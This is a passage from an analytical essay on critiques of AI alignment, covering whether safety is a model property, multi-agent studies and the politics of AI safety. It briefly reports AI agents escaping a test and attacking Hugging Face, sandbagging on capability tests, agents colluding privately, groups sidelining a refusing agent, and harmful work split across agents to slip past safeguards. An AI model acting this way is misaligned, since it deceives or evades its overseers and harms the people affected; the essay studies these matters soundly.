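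Two years earlier, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla on Autopilot had driven into a lorry after failing to distinguish its white side from the sky. The driver could have braked at any moment. AI safety researchers had studied this ability to stop a system under the name "safe interruptibility", and in the narrow sense it worked. But the driver had come to rely on Autopilot and wasn't ready to act. Investigators found that monitoring the steering wheel to check drivers' attention did not keep them engaged.

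Raji and Dobbe also discuss a cancer adviser built on IBM's Watson, on which a Texas hospital spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law prevented the use of patient records, so the system learned from official guidelines and journal articles, and its advice was often too general to help. They add that it could not adapt when a new drug changed the treatment of some lung cancers in 2018. That is a fair illustration of the weakness, but it can't have caused the project's failure, because the hospital had abandoned it by 2017.

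Raji and Dobbe conclude that investigators hardly ever trace such failures to a technical malfunction. This overstates their evidence, because they chose their cases to illustrate a point. In both crashes the software failed to recognise what was in front of the car, and better software would have prevented them. But accidents usually have several causes, and it is often most useful to name one that somebody could have removed at the time. Uber's managers could have reviewed recordings, whereas nobody in 2018 knew how to make a car recognise every pedestrian.

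Critics also count harms that occur before a system does anything. Low-paid workers label disturbing images, and companies collect photos of millions of faces to train recognition software. The critics are right that the finished model is the wrong object to assess for these harms, because no improvement in its behaviour would undo them.

### An email without its attachment

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave the argument its best-known form for language models in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They consider a criminal who asks a chatbot for an email telling an employee that a project deadline is close and asking them to open the attachment. Thousands of honest people send such emails every day. The attachment makes this one a fraud, but the chatbot has no access to it. The chatbot can either refuse to write persuasive emails for anyone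 or write them for everyone, including the criminal.

The request may still contain some clues, but if fraudsters are rare, a model that acts on those clues may mostly refuse honest users. Suppose one in 10,000 people who ask for such an email is a fraudster, and a model can detect 90% of the fraudsters while wrongly suspecting only 1% of the others. Out of a million requests, it would refuse 90 fraudsters and about 10,000 honest users, or about 111 honest users for each fraudster. Großmann cites a more general theoretical result from 2026 by Mattsson and colleagues that if a system can't tell good users from bad ones, any advice that fully helps the good also helps the bad.

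The essay therefore places most defences against misuse outside the model. Email providers have scanned for dangerous links and attachments for decades, and these are the parts of an email that the chatbot could not examine. The company that runs a chatbot can also review accounts afterwards and find, for example, one that requested emails in the name of 300 different banks, even if each request looked innocent by itself.

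Narayanan and Kapoor admit some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so a model should refuse to make them. The essay originally listed nonconsensual sexual images of adults as well. Narayanan and Kapoor withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model can't know whether a person has consented, but they added that it is reasonable for a model to refuse all nude images, though not all emails. The corrected argument depends as much on the harm done by wrong refusals as on what the model can know.

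Narayanan and Kapoor also limit their argument to misuse, and say it applies less strongly to accidents or to a model that cheats for reward. It is therefore not a direct reply to people who fear a system with bad aims of its own. In *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) argues that they are still too sweeping. He thinks some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that deciding which goes where takes skill. Since they had said that aligning models is not useless, O'Keefe's disagreement with them is mostly about their title.

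### From normal to transformative

In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor widened the argument into a general view of AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. By "normal" they meant comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed nearly everything, but over decades, as people built products and reorganised their work. They expected people to stay in control of AI and a growing share of jobs to consist of controlling it. They called the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent.

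The essay was less dismissive of alignment than its reputation suggests. It credited alignment with making language models less harmful and biased, and with slowing down casual attackers. It also addressed the obvious answer to the email example, giving the model more context. A model with access to all of a user's files and accounts could judge intentions better. But that access would break a basic rule of computer security, that a program should have no more access than its task requires, and would give thieves a new way to steal personal data.

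Their general remedy was resilience, meaning a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Critics replied that AI might become dangerous long before the economy had absorbed it. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay for the same institute, answers that slow adoption limits the effect on jobs but not the danger of misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise an office before using a new tool. That danger depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more. Freely available models are only months behind the best, so restricting the best ones delays attackers by a few months at most. Kapoor and Narayanan would use that time to strengthen defences, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals and schools find security flaws in their software. They concede that the change will not be smooth,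 and that restrictions may help in the short run.

Their position also moved closer to that of people who expect much faster change. In November 2025 they wrote the essay *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* with the forecasters behind "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI soon surpasses people at nearly everything. Both groups agreed that alignment is unsolved and that safety therefore can't rest on training alone. They wanted to keep AI from controlling critical systems on its own and from improving itself without monitoring.

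A year later Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation and restated the view. They call advanced AI a transformative technology, which is a smaller change than it sounds because the 2025 essay had already called electricity transformative. More importantly, they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they plan to measure how close AI is to automating AI research. They also say that adapting to AI will take "dramatic institutional change", whereas the 2025 essay held that people could stay in control without drastic policy interventions. They treat alignment as one part of a broad set of defences centred on resilience.

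Resilience works better against harms that happen often and leave most of society intact, such as fraud and computer viruses, because people can learn from each incident. It offers less protection against a single disaster that removes the means of recovery. Großmann, who largely agrees with the view of AI as a normal technology, adds that institutions also change in response to AI, and that these changes can create new risks. Many institutions depend on actions taking some effort. For example, a planning office can read forty objections, but not forty thousand written by AI agents in an afternoon.

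### Aligned agents, misaligned organisations

Großmann's main argument against relying on the model is that alignment does not compose, meaning that systems that are each aligned may not be aligned as a group. If a developer cites a model's alignment as the reason it is safe to release, that alignment has to hold when the model interacts with other aligned systems. If it does not, someone must establish alignment again for the group, and then again for the group together with the people and institutions around it.

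Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested the first of these steps in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They set up an imaginary consulting firm in which copies of one model played managers, specialists and interns and emailed each other. They also gave the whole job to a single copy, which they told to imagine a discussion among the same roles. The firm received ten commissions, modelled on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies. One client was a regional bank that wanted more customers and higher profits, an aim that a real lender had pursued by discriminating against borrowers. In two further tasks, a team of programming agents built a news recommender, where false stories drew more views, and a system for deciding which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, where treating a patient cost eight times as much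 as discharging one.

For the consulting tasks, another model scored each proposal from 1 to 7 on principles adapted from Anthropic's constitution. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics than organisations did, while organisations did better at the client's business goals. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal earned full marks for ethics, but when Shen and colleagues left out all refusals, a gap of 2.27 points remained. Single agents averaged 6.53 and organisations 3.41 on a plan to grow a social media platform, and 5.16 and 3.42 on a plan to sell painkillers. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing where they came from found the same gap, although their scores agreed only moderately with the model's (correlation 0.57).

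Judging from the transcripts, this seems to have happened because each agent worked on a small piece of the problem, such as costs, and lost sight of the ethical limits on the whole. When an agent refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and carried on among themselves, so its objection never reached the agent that wrote the final proposal. Adding a review step alone did not fix this.

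Shen and colleagues claim only that such cases exist. They designed every task so that profit and ethics would conflict, and in the two programming tasks no solution could fully satisfy both. A team that is better at pursuing profit will therefore tend to score worse on ethics, even if it gives ethics no less weight. That may explain part of the gap, but a patient with untreated sepsis would be harmed either way.

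Großmann cites other studies from 2026 in which a group departed from what its members were supposed to do. De Marzo and colleagues counted an agent as aligned if it kept to its own default position, and found that conformity could drive a whole population to the opposite one. Nakamura and colleagues gave agents a shared goal and found that letting them talk in private could lead them to pursue conflicting goals, even though nobody had told them to collude. The group then did worse. Bajaj and colleagues found that changing only the order in which agents interacted could substantially alter the group's decision. Since the models and their prompts stayed the same, this result supports the critics' view that a group's structure matters as well as its members' character.

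It is less clear that these experiments show aligned agents forming a misaligned system. Großmann accepts that none of the studies he cites established that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. An employee who carries on with a harmful plan after a colleague refuses to join isn't acting fully responsibly, and the same standard could apply to an agent. The models may have behaved well alone because their developers had mostly trained and tested them alone. If so, part of the remedy is to train models for teamwork, which still means changing the model.

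Shared resources provide a clearer case, because every agent can serve its user faithfully and the group can still suffer. Suppose ten people share a computer, each through their own agent. An agent can claim extra computing time, which is worth 1 to its user but slows the machine, a loss of 0.3 for each of the ten users. Its own user gains 0.7 overall, so a loyal agent claims the time. When all ten agents do this, each user gains 1 but loses 3, and ends up 2 worse off than if no agent had claimed extra time. A single agent serving all ten users would not claim the time, because each claim produces a gain of 1 and a total loss of 3. But whoever runs that agent decides how to weigh the users' interests. Another approach is to keep the separate agents and give them rules. Truong and colleagues, whom Großmann cites, propose testing whether rules, monitoring and sanctions stop agents from overusing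 what they share.

A harmful loop can form even around a single program that reports nothing false. Großmann uses an example from a 2018 study, by Ensign and colleagues, of software that predicts where crime will occur. In a simplified version, two districts have equal crime, but by chance the records show 60 incidents in one and 40 in the other. Each day the software sends the patrol to the district with more recorded crime, and the patrol records one real incident there. After 100 days the records show 160 incidents against 40. Every entry is accurate, and the records now seem to give excellent reasons for sending the patrol to the first district, even though both districts have equal crime.

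### When the system brings its own context

The email example assumes a model that receives one request and returns one text. An agent that carries out the whole fraud has to build the false login page, send the messages and collect the passwords, so it has the context that the chatbot lacked. Whether it stops then depends on its dispositions. A criminal can still divide the work among several agents so that none sees the whole fraud, and researchers have obtained harmful help this way from models that were each safe alone. But dividing the work takes effort and loses some of the convenience of using an agent.

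Autonomy also weakens the defences outside the model. An email scanner works the same way whoever wrote the message, but an agent can look for ways through the barriers around it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. Developers can respond with stronger barriers and fewer permissions, and usually should. However, an agent with few permissions can do little useful work, and a more capable one will find more of the gaps. Banks try to hire honest staff even though they have vaults and auditors, and developers likewise need agents that won't try to get past the barriers, especially when those agents have broad permissions.

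Safety can be partly a property of a thing even when it also depends on the setting. In the 1860s nitroglycerine killed many people who were transporting it. Alfred Nobel mixed it with a porous earth and sold the result as dynamite, which was far less likely to explode by accident. Better rules for carriers would have saved some lives, but changing the material saved more. The change did nothing to stop people from using dynamite to murder others, so governments still needed laws and police.

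How much the objection matters therefore depends on the sense of alignment. It is strongest for social judiciousness, where the same recommender may do good in one setting and harm in another, and weakest for takeover avoidance. A system's surroundings affect whether it would succeed in taking control, but its desire for control, or whatever corresponds to desire in a machine, is a property of the system itself. Even if an aligned model can do harm, a misaligned one could do more. Großmann's claim that alignment is "not sufficient" doesn't rule out that it is necessary, and he keeps it as one form of risk control.

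### What changed in practice

Researchers have begun to test more than the model itself. In 2023 Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed evaluating AI systems at three levels: what the model can do, what happens when people use it, and how it affects institutions and society. They found that most existing tests covered only the first level. A model may give accurate medical information in a test, for example, but users may misread its answers. Shen and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, likewise concluded that groups of agents need their own safety tests.

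Governments had started earlier and needed less persuading, since they were used to regulating products by their use. Wa Nkongolo describes the impact assessments that Canada pioneered, which require a public agency to evaluate an automated system's risks and document its safeguards before using it. The EU's AI Act sorts systems by risk and bans some uses outright. Wa Nkongolo also describes a proposal called full-stack alignment, under which regulators would examine the system, the organisation that runs it and the institutions around it, so a well-behaved model used by an exploitative lender would fail the inspection.

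The critics can't take credit for all of this. Email providers were filtering spam before anyone wrote about the limits of alignment, and a company that sells access to a chatbot has its own reasons to close criminals' accounts. But developers and policymakers had often inferred, without argument, that a product was safe because its model had passed its tests, and the objection exposed the gap in that inference. It did not show that alignment is ill-posed. "Is this model safe?" is incomplete in the same way as "Is this dose safe?", and people can investigate either question once they specify the setting or the patient.

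Safety is much harder to test outside the laboratory. A developer can run a model through a thousand test questions in an afternoon, but nobody can hold the same election with and without chatbots to compare the results. Defences outside the model also cost money, and most of those who pay for them did not build the model. Narayanan and Kapoor, who did most to recommend such defences, acknowledge that they place a heavy burden on the rest of society. They think developers should bear some of that burden in return for the profits they make from beneficial uses, but know of no legal way to make them do so.

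## Whose interests the framing serves

A company can profit from warning about a dangerous machine if it also offers to build the safe version. Lanier complained in 2014 that fear of a machine takeover enriches an elite, and later critics developed this into a broader political objection to alignment. Their objection combines five claims, each of which could be true without the others: that the pursuit of general AI grew out of eugenics, that nobody can test such a system for safety, that a small, well-funded network defined the field, that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harm, and that alignment gives more power to people who already have it.

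### Where the goal came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly any intellectual task. In 2024 Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and the philosopher Émile Torres published a paper to explain how AGI became a dominant goal in AI, according to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*. They attributed this to a group of overlapping movements whose initials spell TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to improve human bodies and minds, and longtermists think that protecting the far future is among the most important moral tasks.

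*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, explains how Gebru and Torres connect these movements to eugenics. The first eugenicists, who followed the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, wanted some people to have more children and others to have none. A second wave in the 1990s hoped that genetic engineering could "improve" people within a generation. Transhumanism, which twentieth-century eugenicists developed, links the two waves. Gebru and Torres also find the old discriminatory attitudes in today's movements, including a preoccupation with IQ, and point out that sympathetic billionaires have contributed tens of billions of dollars.

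Parts of this history are well established. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, later became president of Britain's Eugenics Society. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, an important early investor, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran. But the goal of general machine intelligence is older than most of the movements in the bundle. Alan Turing wrote about thinking machines in 1950, and the researchers who gave AI its name in the mid-1950s hoped to simulate every feature of intelligence.

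In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the label tells us anything. It covers people who want opposite things. Gebru and Torres include the investor Marc Andreessen, whose 2023 manifesto attacked "existential risk" and "tech ethics" as ideas that hold technology back. They also include the rationalists around MIRI, who want to stop AI development. If a shared intellectual ancestry is compatible with both positions, it can't explain much about either.

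The origin of an idea also doesn't settle whether it is true. Galton also introduced the statistical idea of correlation, which researchers now use to find racial bias in software, and nobody rejects their findings for that reason. An idea's history does matter if people still rely on one of its assumptions without noticing. Here, the most likely such assumption is that intelligence is a single quantity, like IQ. Some warnings about superintelligence seem to assume this, but the worry doesn't depend on it. A system that is very good at breaking into computers but very bad at chemistry could still do great damage. The claim about origins is a reason to ask who chose the problem, but it doesn't show that the problem is false.

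### Testing a system with no defined job

Gebru and Torres make a second argument that doesn't depend on this history. Engineers test a product against a description of what it is for. A driverless taxi company, for example, states the streets, speeds and weather in which its cars may operate, and its engineers test them under those conditions. A system that is supposed to do anything has no such description, so nobody can say which tests would be enough. Its training data are also usually too large for anyone to document properly. Gebru and Torres conclude that an "everything system" is inherently unsafe and that researchers should build well-defined systems instead.

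The difficulty affects even a simple failure rate. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to 0.1% of questions about homework and 5% of questions about doses of medicine. If 1% of its questions are about medicine and the rest about homework, its overall failure rate is about 0.15%. If people hear that it is good at medicine and the share of medical questions rises to 10%, the failure rate becomes 0.59%, about four times as high, although nobody has changed the model. The developer's original figure was correct, but only for the earlier mix of questions.

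One reply is to test each use separately. A hospital that wants the model to draft discharge letters can specify which patients the letters concern and who checks them, then test the model on that job. This is ordinary engineering, and it works just as well with a general-purpose model. It doesn't help with uses that nobody registers, such as a parent asking the model about a dose.

Developers also test for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. These tests don't require a list of uses. If experts who try hard can't get useful help from a model, anyone else is unlikely to, whatever purpose they give. But Jha and colleagues note that a model may deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. The tests also stop being reassuring once a model has the capability. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with additional safeguards because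 it could no longer rule out that the model would give significant help to people trying to make such weapons. The company then had to rely on the safeguards working however people asked, so the missing list of uses became a problem again.

Some people from the movements that Gebru and Torres criticise have also favoured limited systems. Eric Drexler, whose writing on nanotechnology inspired many transhumanists, argued in 2019 that developers could provide very advanced AI as a collection of services with bounded tasks, without building a single general agent. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, still finds the older engineering approach in policy such as the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which recommends narrow uses of data and audits by independent institutions.

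Developers can test a general model for many things, so "cannot be tested" is too strong. But the argument is right that testing leaves a gap in any unqualified claim that a general model is safe.

### A small, well-funded network

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) examines how the AI safety community produces and spreads its ideas. It opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a student group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows online forums, and ends up building language models at a company while reading the forums' safety papers in the evenings. The paper describes four places where the community forms its views: web forums and careers advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. Members then take these views into companies, universities and policy organisations.

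Money helped the network grow quickly. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, made large grants to people and organisations in this community, until his exchange went bankrupt that November. The fund also offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that greatly changed its estimates of the danger from AI. This counts somewhat against the idea that the network pays only for agreement, although the fund still chose the question.

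The funding remains concentrated. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that Coefficient Giving, a funder with close ties to effective altruism, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. Many of the researchers live in the same few cities, work with their friends and publish on a web forum instead of submitting to academic reviewers. When David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked such researchers why, one reason they gave was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

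These habits can affect the results. In 2025 a group of researchers compared work on scheming AI with experiments from the 1970s in which scientists tried to teach apes language. Those scientists were fond of their animals and tended to see sentences in what may have been imitation. The critics worried that people who already expect AI to deceive them will also read too much into a model's behaviour. They took the danger of scheming seriously and wanted better evidence for it, for example from experiments with proper control conditions. Some studies of misaligned behaviour already include such controls, among them the one in which researchers trained copies of o3 on opposite beliefs about the grader.

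Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate AI safety researchers are from AI ethics researchers. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classed 2,874 as purely about safety, 2,959 as purely about ethics and 609 as mixed. They found that 83.1% of co-author collaborations were within one field.

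That figure covers fewer people than it seems to. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' were with other ethics researchers. The overall rate is higher than both, but the three figures fit together exactly if the calculation leaves out every collaboration with a mixed author. Mixed authors made up 51% of the people in the network. Among the specialists, about 47 of every 100 collaborations were within safety, 36 within ethics and 17 between the two. If specialists chose partners regardless of field, about half of their collaborations would be between the two fields.

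Roytburg and Miller also argue that the links between the fields are fragile. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics. But when they shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was 52.9%, so most of this concentration has little to do with the divide. Their study counts joint authorship rather than citation, so it can't show whether the two groups read each other's work.

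The evidence supports the claim that the two groups of specialists mostly work apart. It gives less support to the claim that one network defined the field, since ethics papers slightly outnumbered safety papers at these conferences. The safety community probably has more influence in the places the study left out, such as company reports and web forums. If its members set the agenda there, outsiders have good reason to examine their evidence closely, though it may still be sound.

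### Whether catastrophe crowds out present harm

In 2023 the editors of the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today, and wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". *Big bang, low bar* quotes them and disagrees. The editors' charge assumes that people have a limited amount of concern, so more worry about extinction leaves less for biased software or lost jobs.

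*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Everyone then rated various harms. The table shows how reading about existential risk changed people's ratings of immediate harms, relative to the control group. If the charge were right, the changes would be negative.

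| What participants rated about immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether AI could cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Whether AI could cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Whether AI could cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| How likely they are | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| How likely they are | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| How much they would matter | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
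| How much they would matter | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The last column allows for the many hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested. A low value means that chance alone would rarely produce a change that large. The one negative result narrowly missed the usual threshold of 0.05, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. The headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, but participants still thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

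Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that talk of extinction has not led to sustained public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They also argue that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health.

However, ratings given after reading five headlines are a poor guide to what governments and companies do with limited staff and budgets. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 editorial in *Science*, Lazar and Nelson noted that large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that deal with harm from current systems. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

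Neither example shows that fear of a takeover caused the cuts. Technology companies were cutting many kinds of staff at the time, and Britain's government emphasised crime and national security when it renamed the institute. Officials and experts have also sometimes dealt with both kinds of harm together. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered discrimination as well as dangerous capabilities, and the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, which Roytburg and Miller say largely neglects bias, has a section on it. The distraction claim failed its best test, which concerned public opinion, but it remains open for budgets because nobody has done a comparable study of where the money and staff would otherwise have gone.

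### Who gives the orders

Seth Lazar is a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson had led the White House office that produced the AI Bill of Rights. Their larger point was that governments were treating a young technical field as an authority on questions it could not answer, because making a model do what its developer wants doesn't settle whether the developer should be building it, or for whom. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* similarly describes AGI as largely a commercial idea, citing a report that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can make $100 billion in profits.

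Critics also suspect that money limits what researchers can say. Burrell and Metcalf (2024), in *Introduction for the special issue*, argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists constrain mainstream computer science publications. Transformer's article gives some support for this at OpenAI. A former employee described a large review process in which policy, communications and legal staff checked research papers for unflattering implications, and a former researcher said the bar was much lower for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its dangers. Such filtering is a serious fault, but it doesn't fit the idea that the company gains from exaggerating danger.

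In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophes and hire outside auditors. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. The companies' opposition is evidence that talk of catastrophe doesn't simply serve them, since they would otherwise have had reason to welcome the bill. A critic could plausibly answer that companies like such talk as long as it leads only to voluntary promises. But that is a complaint about companies that don't act on their warnings, and the remedy would be to hold them to what they say.

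The most serious part of the power claim is about what happens if alignment works. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, point out that the methods that can stop a model from explaining how to make a bomb can also stop it from discussing a massacre. They examine three stages at which someone can control a model.

| Where the control acts | Resources needed | Effect | Example |
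|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of pretraining text | Very high | Removes knowledge from the model | Chinese companies filter out text that contains forbidden keywords |
| Later training | Moderate to high | Lasting, though others can partly undo it | China's regulator reportedly requires a set of 5,000 to 10,000 requests that a model must refuse, about half of them political |
| Hidden instructions and filters during use | Low to moderate | Shallow, but quick to change | Elon Musk's company changed the instructions of its chatbot, Grok, to suit his political views |

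Censorship can also spread to models whose developers never intended it. Some Western models avoid sensitive subjects when people write to them in simplified Chinese, because the Chinese government has shaped much of the available text in that script.

The Grok case shows why better alignment research could make matters worse. Some of the new instructions, including one to be more "politically incorrect", led the chatbot to praise Hitler. With more precise methods, its owner could have changed its politics without the embarrassment, and fewer people would have noticed.

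Ball and Hackemann know that every form of alignment suppresses some outputs, so they have to say which cases count as misuse. They count violations of internationally recognised human rights, and control that serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can't see or contest it. The human rights test is fairly clear, but the second test could apply to almost any commercial model whose owner keeps its training secret. They also consider the objection that governments can censor without alignment, for instance by banning foreign models. But a ban only removes a source of information, while a trained model can give millions of people a slanted answer in a friendly tone.

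The same difficulty applies well beyond censorship. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, a Chinese general, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and a court later sent him to prison. Other commanders obeyed and the massacre went ahead, but rulers have always had to allow for the chance that too many people will refuse. A ruler with perfectly obedient machines would not have to, and those machines would meet Christiano's definition of intent alignment.

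Anthropic's constitution tries to deal with this by telling its model not to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. That seems to conflict with the company's wish for a model that accepts human control. The constitution reconciles the two by letting the model refuse openly, as a conscientious objector does, while forbidding it to deceive its overseers or resist being shut down. The distinction is sensible, but it protects people only from users and officials who can't retrain the model, because someone who controls the training can remove the refusal.

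### Outside auditors and concentrated power

Ball and Hackemann work on alignment and oppose stopping it, because badly aligned systems can also do serious harm. They ask for independent auditors with access to training methods and data. Critics of the industry have wanted outside audits for years, and the investigation of OpenAI's agents by METR and Redwood Research shows that people worried about takeover want them too. But an audit depends on the developer's cooperation, and a government that uses a model for propaganda won't let auditors in, so Ball and Hackemann also want standard tests for political bias and suppressed information that anyone can run without the developer's help.

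Großmann argues that technical alignment should complement political and institutional measures rather than replace them, which is close to what Lazar and Nelson wanted. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) proposes judging all work on preventing harm from AI by its merits, including work on bias and misinformation, and *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* finds significant overlap in what the rival groups want. Some people object to a broader definition of AI safety. Mike Solana, of the investment company Founders Fund, is quoted in Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* as calling it a "purposeful confusion of terms" to treat the diversity of generated pictures and the survival of civilisation as one subject.

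Some political critics have also weakened their own case by dismissing the technology, because warnings about censorship and obedient machines are alarming only if the systems work. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* criticises writers who call language models glorified autocomplete and the industry a confidence trick. If those writers were right, there would be little to do except wait for the bubble to burst.

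People who agree that concentrated power is dangerous disagree about the remedy. Ball and Hackemann want many competing models, so that no company or government decides what everyone can read. Many people who fear a takeover or a home-made pathogen would rather have the most capable systems in fewer hands and under closer supervision. Adding developers increases the chance that one of them will be careless, but limiting their number gives more power to whoever controls them. Auditors can report on how developers behave but can't decide how many there should be.
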